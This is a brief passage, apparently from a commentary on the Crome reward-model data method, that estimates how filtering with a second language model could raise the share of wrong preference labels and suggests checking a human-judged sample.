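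In practice, Srivastava and colleagues used one language model to verify Crome's data and another to filter them, and this filtering can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the new labels are wrong and the filtering model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, whether or not the label is right. A filter that kept only the pairs where the model disagreed with the label would keep 20% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, so 31% of the labels it kept would be wrong. Crome also keeps pairs where the model is unsure, so the real figure could be quite different.

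A researcher could find out by asking people to judge a random sample of a few hundred filtered pairs.
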